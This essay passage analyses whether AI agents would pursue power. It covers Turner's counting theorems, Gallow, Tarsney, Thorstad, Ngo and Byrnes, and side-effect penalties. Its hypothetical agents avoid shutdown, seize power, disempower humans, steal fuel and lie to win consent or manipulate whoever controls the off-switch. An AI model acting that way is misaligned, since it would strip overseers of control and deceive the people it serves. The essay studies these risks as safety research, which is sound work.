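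- If the agent halts in both regions, then at the second step it can halt or burn any of four bits in each of them. That gives it 5 × 5 = 25 possible combinations.
- If it burns the bit, region *h* has three usable bits left and the agent has one unit of energy. It has 4 × 5 = 20 combinations that don't use the energy, 15 that reverse a bit in region *h* and 16 that reverse a bit in region *a*. The total is 51.

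If all the scores differ, 51/76 of the variants, or about 67%, prefer to burn the bit. These goals don't have to be about collecting 1s. For example, a variant might give its highest score to the history in which the agent burns that bit and then reverses a particular bit in region *a*, which requires energy.

Using up the world to gain resources doesn't always give the agent more choice, though. Suppose there is only one region, with two bits. If the agent halts first, it has three actions next, since it can halt again or burn either bit. If it burns a bit first, it also has three, since it can halt, burn the other bit or reverse the other bit. Burning gains the agent energy but destroys a bit it could have burned later, so the variants split evenly.

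The number of histories open to an agent also depends on whether we count a failed attempt as an action. An agent with no rocket can still send the command to launch one. Suppose we define an AI system's actions as the text it produces, and it can produce any text at every step while it is running. Becoming rich wouldn't give it more texts to choose from, but being switched off would leave it unable to produce any. Most unrestricted goals over its actions and observations would then favour staying switched on, but no similar majority would favour becoming rich. If we instead count launching a rocket as an action only when there is a rocket to launch, as the regional model does, owning one gives the agent more possible histories.

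So an unrestricted goal over world-histories doesn't always produce an even split. It does when the agent's choices can't affect how many actions it will have later, which is a strange assumption about an agent that somebody could destroy or switch off.

### From utility functions to preferences

The argument about AI risk that Rohin Shah criticised assumes only that an agent's preferences meet conditions such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Turner has shown that the counts apply to these preferences too.

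Suppose an agent prefers the ghost to the cherry and the cherry to the apple, and is indifferent between getting the cherry for certain and tossing a fair coin for the ghost or the apple. We can represent its preferences by giving the ghost, cherry and apple utilities of 10, 5 and 0. If we swap the ghost and the apple throughout its ranking of lotteries, we get an agent that prefers the apple to the cherry and the cherry to the ghost. We can represent the new preferences by swapping the utilities of the ghost and the apple.

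The same works for any permutation φ, which is a rule that replaces each outcome with another (or with itself) so that no two outcomes have the same replacement. Let φ(L) be the lottery we get by replacing every outcome in lottery L in this way. Define the new preferences so that

the new agent prefers M to L exactly when the old agent prefers φ(M) to φ(L).

If u represents the old preferences, the old agent prefers φ(M) to φ(L) exactly when φ(M) has the higher expected utility. The expected utility of φ(M) is the average of u(φ(o)) over the outcomes o in M, weighted by their probabilities. So the function

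u′(o) = u(φ(o))

represents the new preferences, and they meet the four conditions as well. ∎

Adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, changes neither the preferences it represents nor what the agent chooses, so we can use any of these versions. Two different variants of the same function have the same highest and lowest values, so neither can be a shifted or rescaled version of the other, and they must represent different preferences. The members of each family of preferences therefore match the members of a family of utility functions one for one, and the same share of both families favours each option.

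In the pixel world, therefore, at least 16/17 of the permuted versions of any such preferences over picture sequences weakly favour pixel 2. If the preferences are instead over action-observation histories and a disabled agent keeps all its actions, the permuted versions split evenly between the first moves. Shah's construction showed that every behaviour fits some preferences of this kind. The even split also means that no first move is favoured by more of these preferences than any other, so learning that the agent meets the four conditions is no evidence about whether it will keep control.

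An agent with no preferences that chose its picture sequence at random from the 17 would also flip pixel 2 with probability 16/17, so when there is a majority, the four conditions alone do not explain it.

Turner thinks goal-directed behaviour may follow more naturally from consistent use of resources, as in John Wentworth's account. An agent that wastes resources in one situation has less freedom in others. How it divides its resources between situations would show how much it cares about each, without anyone having to assume a utility function at the start.

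## Does a result about most goals predict what an agent will do?

In the pixel world, at least 16/17 of the permuted variants of any utility function over picture sequences favour the move that keeps control. This is a fraction of functions, so to predict what an agent will do, we also need to know how likely the agent is to have each function.

If every variant in a family is equally likely, the share of variants that favour a move is also the probability that the agent favours it. Otherwise, we can infer very little from that share about what the agent will do. In the Pac-Man example, only two of the six variants favour going left, but if the designers are 90% likely to produce one of those two, the agent will probably go left.

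Two philosophers have tried to work out how much we can predict if we assume almost nothing about the agent's goal.

### An agent with random desires

J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are a complete mystery to us. The agent gives a number to each way the world could be. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow explained that a "world" here includes all of history and every region of space, so these are goals over world-histories. He makes three main assumptions about the numbers:

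- We expect the same number, μ, for every world.
- Each number is as likely to be above μ by any given amount as below it by the same amount.
- Learning how much the agent likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

Gallow also assumes that a world includes the agent's choices, so different acts always lead to different worlds. He thinks we shouldn't rule out in advance that an agent that wants to calculate the digits of π might dislike interrupting its work to conquer humanity.

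His central result is that the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. To see why, reflect every number about μ, so that μ + x becomes μ − x. This reverses the agent's preference between the two acts, and the reflected desires are exactly as likely as the original ones. ∎

With three or more acts, however, some can be more likely than others to be the best. Gallow finds three such biases.

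The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose two acts each lead to a certain world, and a third tosses a fair coin between two other worlds. If the worlds' utilities are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, each of the certain acts has about a 34.8% chance of being best, and the coin toss has about a 30.4% chance. The coin toss's expected utility is the average of two worlds' utilities, so it is less often extreme.

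The second bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can choose between prizes *a* and *b* with its current desires, or first adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Keeping its desires lets it choose the better of two histories, while changing them leaves it only one. If the numbers it assigns to the three histories come from the same distribution, keeping is better with probability 2/3, even though the agent may care about the change itself.

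*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the usual argument for this kind of bias on the grounds that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so hasn't failed to take the means to a goal it has. But Gallow's agent decides while it still has its old desires, and those desires rank the histories that would follow. His result requires only that the agent acts on that ranking.

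The third bias is towards acts that leave more choices for later. Suppose an agent is offered ten prizes, one a day, and can take only one. It takes the first prize only if it prefers that prize to the other nine, so it waits with probability 9/10.

Gallow uses "bias" to mean only that an act is more likely than it would be if all *n* available acts were equally likely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they still probably won't pick 500,000,000.

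### Why resources don't follow

Gallow objects to the step from "resources would be useful to have" to "the agent will pursue them". Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become one, because he cares more about the time it would take. An agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop on the way to hoard resources.

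Gallow argues that a claim about low costs is already a claim about an agent's desires, because a cost is something the agent doesn't want. This is his reply to the suggestion that a superintelligent agent would find resources much less costly to acquire. The regional model includes such a claim, since it assumes that the agent doesn't care what happens in region i, an assumption Gallow doesn't make.

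His three biases also don't generally favour acquiring resources. New technology can make the future harder to predict, so the first bias may count against developing it. The third bias may not favour eliminating humans either. Humans could destroy the agent, but they also force it to make decisions, so a future without them might contain fewer choices.

The third bias doesn't always favour survival either. In Gallow's example, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again.

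If the agent can play at most one round, it is equally likely to prefer either option. If it can play up to two, and its desires again come from a normal distribution, it plays the first round with a probability of about 64%, because playing, unlike the safe option, can lead to another choice.

This example is contrived, since an agent that stays safe usually still has many choices to make. But it agrees with the counts for action-observation histories, where most goals favored keeping control only if losing it left the agent with fewer actions.

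### The million-step objection

A commenter on Gallow's draft complained that none of his examples involved anything like acquiring technology, and suggested one that did. In this example, the world consists of 1,000 numbers and lasts for a million steps. The agent can edit the numbers directly, or it can first improve its ability to edit them. The commenter expected most random agents to improve this ability early.

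Gallow replied that he didn't know what would happen in this case. The agent is more likely to start by gaining power because more plans begin that way, but less likely to because those plans leave more to chance. He was confident only that the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans.

The commenter answered that this result means something different when the options are long sequences of actions. Suppose plan A is a million edits that each change one number by 0.01, and plan B is one improvement in technology followed by 999,999 edits of 0.1. The agent is equally likely to prefer A or B, but almost every optimal plan could begin with the improvement. Similarly, any two lottery tickets are equally likely to win, but somebody who holds most of them will probably win.

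That is a sound objection to drawing conclusions about first steps from a comparison of two complete plans, but it doesn't show that most of the best plans begin with the improvement. The commenter assumes that the world is deterministic and that the improvement doesn't change the number of available actions, so every first action leaves the same number of possible histories. If each history's score comes independently from the same distribution, improving technology is no more likely to be the best first action than any other.

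A smaller example illustrates that ignoring the agent's actions isn't enough to change this. An agent has three steps and cares only about the final position of a dial that starts at 0. It can move the dial by 1 at each step, or use the first step for an upgrade and then move the dial by 10 at each of the other two.

| | Possible final positions |
| --- | --- |
| No upgrade | −3, −1, 1, 3 |
| Upgrade | −20, 0, 20 |

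The upgrade lets the agent move the dial further, but to fewer positions. If the seven positions have scores drawn independently from the same distribution, the upgrade is better with a probability of only 3/7.

Now suppose nearby positions have almost the same score, while the scores of distant positions remain independent. All four positions in the first row then have about the same score as position 0, which the agent can also reach with the upgrade. So the agent loses almost nothing by taking the upgrade, and about two-thirds of the time it gains by moving the dial to −20 or 20.

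The commenter's conclusion therefore depends on similar outcomes having similar scores. A Gaussian process, one of the distributions the commenter suggested, can have this property. Other readers of the draft also objected to Gallow's independence assumption, arguing that worlds that share features should have related scores.

This seems right. If scores are independent, knowing that an agent scores one history highly gives us no information about how it would score the same history with one grain of sand moved. Few goals that anyone has described have this property.

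Gallow chose the distribution he thought was most natural, as a charitable reading of Bostrom, and challenged his critics to say which one they would use instead. The challenge is fair, because anyone who drops independence has to say which histories count as similar, which is a substantial assumption about the agent's goal.

### Ranking options by power

Christian Tarsney makes weaker assumptions in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He allows any probability distribution over utility functions that meets three conditions:

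- Any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as each of its permuted variants.
- No range of possible utility functions has zero probability.
- The agent is practically certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes.

The utilities of different outcomes don't have to be independent, and they don't have to be symmetric about an average.

Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries over outcomes. In the simplest case, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and more. A random agent is then more likely to choose the position that gives more power.

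Tarsney uses this definition to derive several of the usual instrumental goals. An agent that has been destroyed can't affect anything, so it is left with a single lottery. If it could have got the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power. Free information can't reduce an agent's power, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. He considers the case for resources weaker, since it relies on the idealisation that money or energy helps with any goal.

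The argument about survival becomes weaker if outcomes are whole histories. A living agent can choose to do nothing from now on, but it can't bring about the history in which somebody destroyed it. So neither survival nor destruction offers all the lotteries over histories that the other does.

Tarsney also has a broader definition of power that covers such cases. Two positions give equal power if we can turn the set of lotteries one offers into the set the other offers by relabelling the outcomes. If one position offers a relabelled copy of everything the other does, a random agent is at least as likely to choose that position as the other.

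Even so, many positions are impossible to rank. Tarsney's proof compares two kinds of influence, which are easiest to see with four outcomes:

- **Veto:** The agent rules out one outcome, and the other three each have a probability of 1/3.
- **Boost:** The agent gives one outcome a probability of 1/2, and the other three each have a probability of 1/6.

| Utilities of the four outcomes | Best result with a veto | Best result with a boost |
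| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent is easy to please and mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the second is hard to please and wants the best possible chance of the one good outcome. Permuting either agent's utilities doesn't change which kind of influence it prefers. Unless we know which kind of agent is more common, we can't say whether a random agent would prefer a veto or a boost.

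Under Gallow's assumptions, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either kind of influence, because reflecting the utilities of an agent that is easy to please produces one that is hard to please. But this even split comes from assuming that the two kinds of agent are equally common, which ignorance alone doesn't justify.

### Near-absolute power

The difficulty of ranking positions matters less if an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly unlimited power. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser can do better than absolute power, whatever its goal. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available probabilities change expected utility only slightly.

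For example, an agent might assign utility 0 to its worst outcome and 1 to its best. If it seizes power, it gets its best outcome with probability 0.99 and its worst otherwise. If the attempt fails, which happens with probability p, it also gets its worst outcome. The expected utility of trying to seize power is then 0.99(1 − p).

An agent that otherwise expects 0.5 would accept a risk of failure of up to about 49%, while one that otherwise expects 0.98 would accept only about 1%. Tarsney's prediction therefore has exceptions when an agent's prospects are already good or when seeking power has large downsides.

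He expects it to be much less useful in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people don't come close to absolute power. Pursuing power in such a world is risky and rules out some things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life.

Goals over histories allow a further exception, because an agent that has seized power can't use it to bring about a history in which it never did. An agent that cares enough about never seizing power may refuse even absolute power over everything that happens afterwards.

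Tarsney mentions such preferences but leaves a full treatment for later work. He suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent's goals, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so power could still be the more likely choice on balance. This argument is reasonable for an agent with random preferences, but less so for one whose designers have tried to make it averse to seeking power, because then we know something about its goals.

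He also notes that precise probabilities matter less when the stakes are so high. A 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. The same applies to some of Gallow's results, since an even split between two acts isn't reassuring if one of them is a catastrophe. Gallow proves that the probability that the agent chooses any given one of *n* acts is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. That minimum is 25% for three acts, but it soon becomes tiny as *n* grows.

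### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad argues that the counting results of Turner and colleagues are about the wrong behaviour. They concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown but, like the regional theorems, do not show that an agent would go on to permanently disempower humans.

Avoiding shutdown is relevant to a different part of the argument. If somebody objects that we could simply switch off an AI system that was trying to take over, we can reply that it would probably resist. This reply assumes that the system is already trying to take over.

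Turner and colleagues do connect results about most goals to what agents will do. They conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad points out that they give no extended argument for this.

Whether disempowering humans is the best way for an agent to avoid shutdown depends on its situation and on what else it cares about. For some agents, humans are plausibly the main threat to survival, which would give those agents a reason to disempower them. Others might avoid shutdown by hiding, copying themselves, or being so useful that nobody wants to switch them off.

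More power for one agent doesn't have to mean less for another. In one of Tarsney's examples, friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney expects power to become at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves the exact conditions open.

### Dreamland

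Thorstad's second objection is that the counting method leads to an absurd conclusion. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Nothing happens there except harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most variants of any reward function favour entering it.

Thorstad argues that this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If they accept the conclusion, we can easily make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, they give up the kind of counting their own argument about shutdown relies on.

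To illustrate the second option, suppose a patient agent cares only about where it ends up. It can choose from one shutdown state, 9 states in the outside world and 90 in Dreamland.

| | Shutdown | Outside world | Dreamland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 states have different scores | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| All Dreamland states share one score | 9% | 82% | 9% |

Each percentage is the share of variants that favour that destination. In the second row, we permute 11 scores instead of 100 because Dreamland has only one score.

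Turner's answer to the worry about Pac-Man's "game over" screen also supports the second row, provided the agent's reward function can't distinguish one count of sheep from another. Most goals in this example then still favor avoiding shutdown, and we don't have to give up counting goals altogether.

But a goal that does respond to the number of sheep gives every Dreamland state its own score, so the count depends on the goal. The dial example had the same problem, since the value of the upgrade depended on whether nearby positions had similar scores.

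The first option wouldn't give us much safety in practice. An agent that wants paperclips has no reason to enter Dreamland, which contains none, even though 90% of the variants of its goal favour going there.

### What permuted goals say about one agent

The paperclip agent illustrates Thorstad's third objection. An agent maximises its own utility function, not the permuted variants. The variants matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them instead.

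In an example from Thorstad, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. If we add blackmail and murder as options, three-quarters of the variants produced by such swaps favour a crime, but this doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

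The best defence of counting goals is that AI training may be less reliable than a decent upbringing. If training has little control over which outcomes a system values, the system may realistically end up with a permuted variant of the intended goal. But Thorstad doesn't think a superintelligent system would need perfect training data or a perfect capacity for moral learning to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

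Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up its research. The model's answer was no, on the grounds that its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

An answer in a chat is weak evidence about what a system would do if it had the chance, but it illustrates how training can make one pattern of responses far more likely than its permuted variants. Counting permutations can't settle how far this extends to motives, so both sides need evidence about what training produces.

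### Would simpler goals bring convergence back?

One alternative to treating all goals as equally likely is to give simpler goals higher probability. In an online exchange with Richard Ngo, Turner agreed that drawing goals over universe-histories uniformly might not lead to instrumental convergence. But he conjectured that under a simplicity weighting, utility functions that favour seeking power might account for most of the probability.

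He reasoned that a simple rule usually can't grade every detail of a history. It is more likely to reward something that an agent can get repeatedly, in many situations. An agent with such a goal has a reason to protect itself so that it can keep collecting the reward.

The usual way to make this precise is to give a utility function a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, so each extra bit halves the weight.

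We can then check how much of the counting argument survives. Suppose a function u favours losing control, while N of its permuted variants favour keeping it. We can describe each of those variants by describing u and then specifying which scores to exchange. Specifying one of N exchanges takes about log₂ N bits, plus a fixed c bits for the instructions. So

weight of each variant ≥ 2^−(K + c + log₂ N) = (weight of u) × 2⁻ᶜ / N

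and the N variants together have a weight of at least 2⁻ᶜ times that of u. With equal probabilities, they would have N times the weight of u. Here N cancels out, and if c is 10, the guarantee is only about a thousandth of u's weight.

This is only a lower bound, and the variants that favour control could be much simpler than it assumes. It supports Turner's weaker claim that a simplicity-weighted distribution gives non-negligible probability to goals that favour seeking power, but it doesn't establish that those goals are the majority.

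Goals about actions can also be very simple. "Wave at every step" is a short rule, and so is "flip pixel 1 at every step", which requires the fatal first move. A preference for simplicity makes bizarre lists of scores less likely, but it doesn't rule out goals like these.

Suppose, in the pixel world, that a share w of the probability goes to goals that depend only on the pictures, and the rest to goals that can also depend on actions. If permuted variants within each group are equally likely and no scores are tied, the probability of preferring pixel 2 to pixel 1 is

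w × 16/17 + (1 − w) × 1/2

That is about 59% if w is 0.2, and about 72% if w is 0.5. So the conjecture doesn't require every simple goal to ignore actions. The strength of the convergence depends on how many simple goals ignore actions, and on whether the simple goals about actions split evenly.

People generally want results from AI systems, so the goals they try to specify are also much more structured than a random list of scores for histories. This is a reason to expect convergence in the systems people try to build, but it depends on what people want and not on simplicity alone.

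### Reasoning from optimal policies

Ngo's more basic objection was that the theorems are about optimal policies, which he thought were the wrong thing to study even if we knew the right distribution over reward functions. In anything like the real world, an optimal policy would be impossibly complicated and require infinite computing power. Ngo said he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the strategy game StarCraft, but could still confidently predict that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, wouldn't take over the world.

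He also distinguished a reward function from the goals an agent learns from it. An intelligent planner that starts with no goals may well develop convergent instrumental goals if you train it on a random reward function. But an untrained neural network trained the same way may get stuck on a mediocre way of earning reward and never form anything we would call a goal. Training might also tend to produce agents that follow rules about their own conduct, whatever the reward function.

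Turner initially defended optimal policies as a useful simplification. We can't predict how the chess champion Garry Kasparov will open a game, but we can be sure he won't let an amateur checkmate him in two moves. Similarly, if we can see that an agent would get more reward by avoiding shutdown, a superintelligent agent should see it too.

This answers the worry about computing power, at least when the better option is obvious, but not the worry about learned goals. Kasparov avoids checkmate because he wants to win, and Ngo asked whether a trained system would want its reward in the same way.

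Turner and Tadepalli's later results don't assume that trained agents are even approximately optimal, and they also cover agents that choose the worst outcome or a random one. They require only that a decision-making process be retargetable, which means roughly that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The results therefore depend much less on optimal policies, but they still count how many settings lead to each set of outcomes, and a developer doesn't choose settings at random.

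Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and that failing to listen to him had been a serious error that made Turner's own work much less impactful. He still thought we could learn something interesting from the theorems about an agent's internal utility function, defined over the concepts it uses to plan.

On this view, we can't infer from an agent's reward function which version of the pixel world applies to it. An agent rewarded in training only for the pictures might still have learned to care which buttons it presses.

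## Do goals about how things are done remove the incentive?

An agent that cares which actions it takes may leave a useful resource alone because it objects to what it would have to do to get it. For example, almost anyone could use more money, but most people don't steal it even when they could get away with it.

Byrnes distinguishes agents with goals about how things are done from agents with preferences purely about future states, because the former also care about what happens along the way. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he attributes both the power and the danger of advanced AI to preferences about future states. Wanting an ambitious result is the best way to bring it about, but it also leads to instrumental convergence. He expects a superintelligent AI to have some preferences about future states and thinks it could have other kinds too.

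### Paperclips, with humans in control

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes sketches an AI that has both goals about outcomes and goals about how things are done. He wants it to be corrigible, meaning that it doesn't try to stop people from switching it off or changing its goals. It should repair its off-switch if it breaks, but it shouldn't press the switch itself or persuade anyone else to.

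The AI assesses how well each plan it considers fits the concept "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe", and how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". It then combines the two assessments and picks a plan that does well on both.

No ranking of far-future states can express the concept of humans remaining in control, because an AI that only wanted humans to *end up* in control could disempower everybody now and hand power back much later.

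How much this protects us depends on how the AI combines the two assessments. Byrnes leaves that open, suggesting a weighted average "or something more complicated". Suppose each assessment is a score from 0 to 1. A modest plan scores 0.4 for paperclips and 1 for human control, while a takeover scores 1 for paperclips and 0 for human control.

| Method of combining | Modest plan | Takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
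| Average with equal weights | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Average with a weight of 0.7 on paperclips | 0.58 | 0.7 |
| Multiplication | 0.4 | 0 |

As with the fixed bonus for leaving region h alone, enough paperclips will outweigh human control in a weighted average, unless the paperclip score has an upper limit. Multiplying the two scores avoids this as long as a takeover gets exactly 0 for human control.

Byrnes doesn't claim to know how an AI could learn these concepts reliably, or claim that "the humans will remain in control" is exactly the right one. He offers the sketch as a reply to people who think this kind of goal can't work. It shows that an agent can plan ambitiously without judging plans only by their results.

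### Two meanings of "trajectory"

Byrnes originally called his second category "preferences over trajectories". A commenter objected that Alex Turner had found that such preferences lead to even more power-seeking than preferences over states.

Turner's finding holds for goals about what the agent sees, such as the pictures in the pixel world. But Byrnes was using "trajectory" in the widest sense. His example in the discussion was a duty not to turn left at this moment, which ranks every history in which the agent turns left as tied for last and all the others as tied for first. That goal is about an action, and once goals can depend on actions, there may no longer be a majority that favors keeping control.

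Turner and Byrnes also address different questions. Turner's counts cover every way of reassigning the scores, while Byrnes was asking whether designers could pick out one particular goal that doesn't lead to power-seeking. Both can be right, since most goals in a class may lead to power-seeking even though some don't. Byrnes later replaced "trajectories" with "any other kind of preference" to avoid the confusion.

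So knowing that a goal concerns the course of events isn't enough to tell whether it removes the incentive. Even goals that all forbid the same act can have very different effects, as a small example shows.

### Taking a neighbour's fuel

An agent wants to heat its greenhouse but has no fuel. Its neighbour has four units, and each unit is worth 1 to the agent. Elsewhere in the town, other people will commit five thefts this year. The agent could also use the neighbour's fuel to run a security patrol that would prevent three of these thefts.

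Suppose one version of the agent loses 5 points for each theft it commits, and another loses 5 points for each theft anyone commits.

| Plan | Fuel for the greenhouse | Thefts by the agent | Thefts by anyone | Score for "no theft by me" | Score for "as little theft as possible" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the fuel | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | −25 |
| Steal it for the greenhouse | 4 | 1 | 6 | −1 | −26 |
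| Steal it for the patrol | 0 | 1 | 3 | −5 | −15 |

The "no theft by me" agent leaves the neighbour's fuel alone because its goal removes the reason to steal, but it still has a reason to want fuel. It would buy fuel or dig up fuel that nobody owns, and it might outbid the neighbour for next winter's supply.

With a penalty of 3, this agent would steal, because the fuel is worth 4. A penalty that grows with the amount taken works better. If the agent loses 1.5 points for each unit it steals, it won't steal, however large the tank is, as long as no unit is ever worth more than 1.5 points to it.

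An absolute ban, which ranks every history containing a theft by the agent below every history without one, doesn't depend on the price of fuel. But it runs into trouble when the agent is unsure what counts as theft. Suppose the agent finds four units of fuel by the road, and there is a probability p that they belong to the neighbour. With a penalty of k, the agent takes the fuel if

4 − pk > 0

If k is 100, the agent accepts a risk of up to 4%. Under an absolute ban, it can't accept any risk, although almost everything it might buy has some small chance of being stolen. An absolute ban also violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, because even the slightest chance of theft makes a gamble worse than going without fuel.

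The ban could even bring back the incentive to seek power. If every option carries some risk that the agent will steal, it will put lowering that risk ahead of everything else. It might shut itself down, but if it expected somebody to restart it and make it steal, it might instead seek enough power to prevent that.

Ignoring small risks doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that ignores any risk below 1% can take a hundred actions, each with an independent 0.9% chance of being theft, and the chance that at least one is theft is about 60%. Philosophers have the same difficulty with human rights. According to Reason's discussion of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, which has the same title as the book, Nozick spent the central chapter of the first part on acts that only risk violating someone's rights, and developed only a partial theory of them.

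### Stealing to prevent theft

The "as little theft as possible" agent steals the fuel and runs the patrol. It commits one theft and prevents three, so the total falls from five to three.

The political philosopher Robert Nozick called a view with this structure a "utilitarianism of rights", because it treats rights violations as a quantity to minimise. He held that rights are side constraints, which limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains, he based this on the separateness of persons. Each person has only one life, so a benefit to others doesn't make up for sacrificing that person.

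Killing is the usual example. Rawling, in *Deontology*, contrasts the view that you may never intentionally kill an innocent person, even to prevent many such killings by others, with the consequentialist view that you may have to kill one person to reduce the number of killings. Many philosophers find something odd about the absolute prohibition, because if violations are so bad, it is unclear why you shouldn't commit one to prevent two. Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, describes a case where harming one person would stop two other people from harming two more, and notes that most of us still think harming that person is wrong.

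A prohibition on stealing is much less likely to make an agent seek power than a goal of minimising theft by anyone. An agent with the second goal has a use for cameras, locks, informers and a police force, and the chance of theft somewhere in the world never quite reaches zero. It might also see that abolishing property or killing everyone would end theft.

Increasing the penalty makes this worse. In the example, the agent prefers the patrol to the greenhouse whenever the penalty is above 4/3, and the higher the penalty, the more it will give up to prevent a theft. If the goal is instead "no theft by me", a higher penalty makes stealing less attractive, at least when the agent knows what counts as stealing.

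A milder version of the problem can affect even the "no theft by me" agent. Suppose it expects a hacker to take it over next winter and make it steal three times. If it aims to minimize the total number of thefts it ever commits, it may steal a padlock today to keep the hacker out.

### Fuel only with consent

Suppose the agent scores one point for each unit of fuel it gets with the owner's consent. Stolen fuel earns no points, so the agent has no incentive to steal, however much fuel the neighbour has. It would still be indifferent to stealing, so it needs a small penalty for theft to break the tie. If stolen fuel counted for even a tenth of its usual value and there were no penalty, the agent would take whatever the neighbour refused to sell.

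The agent now has a reason to obtain consent, which it can do in good or bad ways. Suppose the neighbour has a 30% chance of accepting an honest offer, but a 90% chance of accepting if the agent lies about a coming ban on private fuel tanks. The honest offer has an expected score of 1.2 and the lie 3.6, so a penalty for lying would have to be more than 2.4 to make the agent honest.

The discussion under *Consequentialism & corrigibility* raised the same problem for the off-switch. Byrnes proposed that the AI should most prefer that nobody presses the switch, next that somebody presses it and the AI turns off, and least that somebody presses it and the AI stays on. A commenter pointed out that an AI with these preferences would have a reason to manipulate whoever might press the switch. People probably want their decision to *cause* the shutdown, but the ranking only requires the two to occur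 together.

Requiring informed and uncoerced consent would rule out the lie about fuel tanks, but it would also make every deal uncertain. If the neighbour mumbles a reply that is 80% likely to be valid consent, the agent takes the fuel unless the penalty for a mistake is more than 16. Wealth helps the agent whichever definition of consent the designers choose, because a richer agent can offer a better price.

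### What would otherwise have happened

We can't always tell from what happened whether an AI system would have shut down if asked. Two systems could behave identically for a year in which nobody presses the switch, even though only one of them would have shut down if asked. Their histories may look exactly alike from the outside, so a goal that depends only on outwardly visible events can't favour that system over the other.

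Several proposals for safer AI score an agent by comparing what happens with what would have happened if it had acted differently. If the designers fix a model of how the world works, they can calculate this comparison from the history. But the same history can then get different scores under different models.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, study agents that lose points for disrupting their surroundings. At each step the agent receives

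reward − β × (difference between the actual state and a baseline state)

where β sets the size of the penalty. The choice of baseline turns out to matter a great deal:

- **The starting state.** In a small simulated restaurant, a person is about to eat some sushi on a conveyor belt. An agent with this baseline takes the sushi off the belt, because eating it would be an irreversible change. (The agent that valued paperclips only if region h stayed untouched had a similar reason to stop people building a house.)
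- **What would have happened if the agent had never acted.** The agent now leaves the sushi alone. But in another simulation, it earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt and then puts the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken without it.
- **What would have happened if the agent had done nothing at the last step.** This removes both incentives. To catch delayed damage, the designers also have to compare how each state would develop if the agent did nothing from then on.

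How the difference is measured affects whether the agent gathers resources. Krakovna and colleagues introduce relative reachability, which measures the average loss in how easily the agent could reach each possible state. It ignores gains, so the agent would face no penalty for acquiring unowned fuel if that only gave it more options. Even taking the neighbour's fuel might bring only a very small penalty until the agent burned it, since the agent could still put it back. A related measure, attainable utility, penalises both gains and losses in what the agent could achieve, so it directly discourages stockpiling.

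Either way, the penalty is finite. Krakovna and colleagues intend this, because they think an agent should not break a vase just to save a few seconds but should break eggs when somebody asks for an omelette. A finite penalty also means that a big enough reward can outweigh the penalty for serious damage.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to harm it on purpose, as with a person's political beliefs. Their agent scores an action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action. Changing the delicate part therefore does not raise the action's score.

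In their example, the agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. The agent can take the long path for a reward of 1, or push the person into the river and take the short path for a reward of 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person. The new agent plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it takes the long path.

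A penalty of 11 for pushing people would also work here, since 10 − 11 is less than 1. But if the ice cream were worth 20, the ordinary agent would push people, since 20 − 11 is 9. The path-specific agent would still take the long path, because it counts no benefit from pushing.

This agent isn't trying to keep the person out of the river, though. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path and doesn't try to help. Unlike the agent that minimises theft, it has no reason to guard what it won't exploit.

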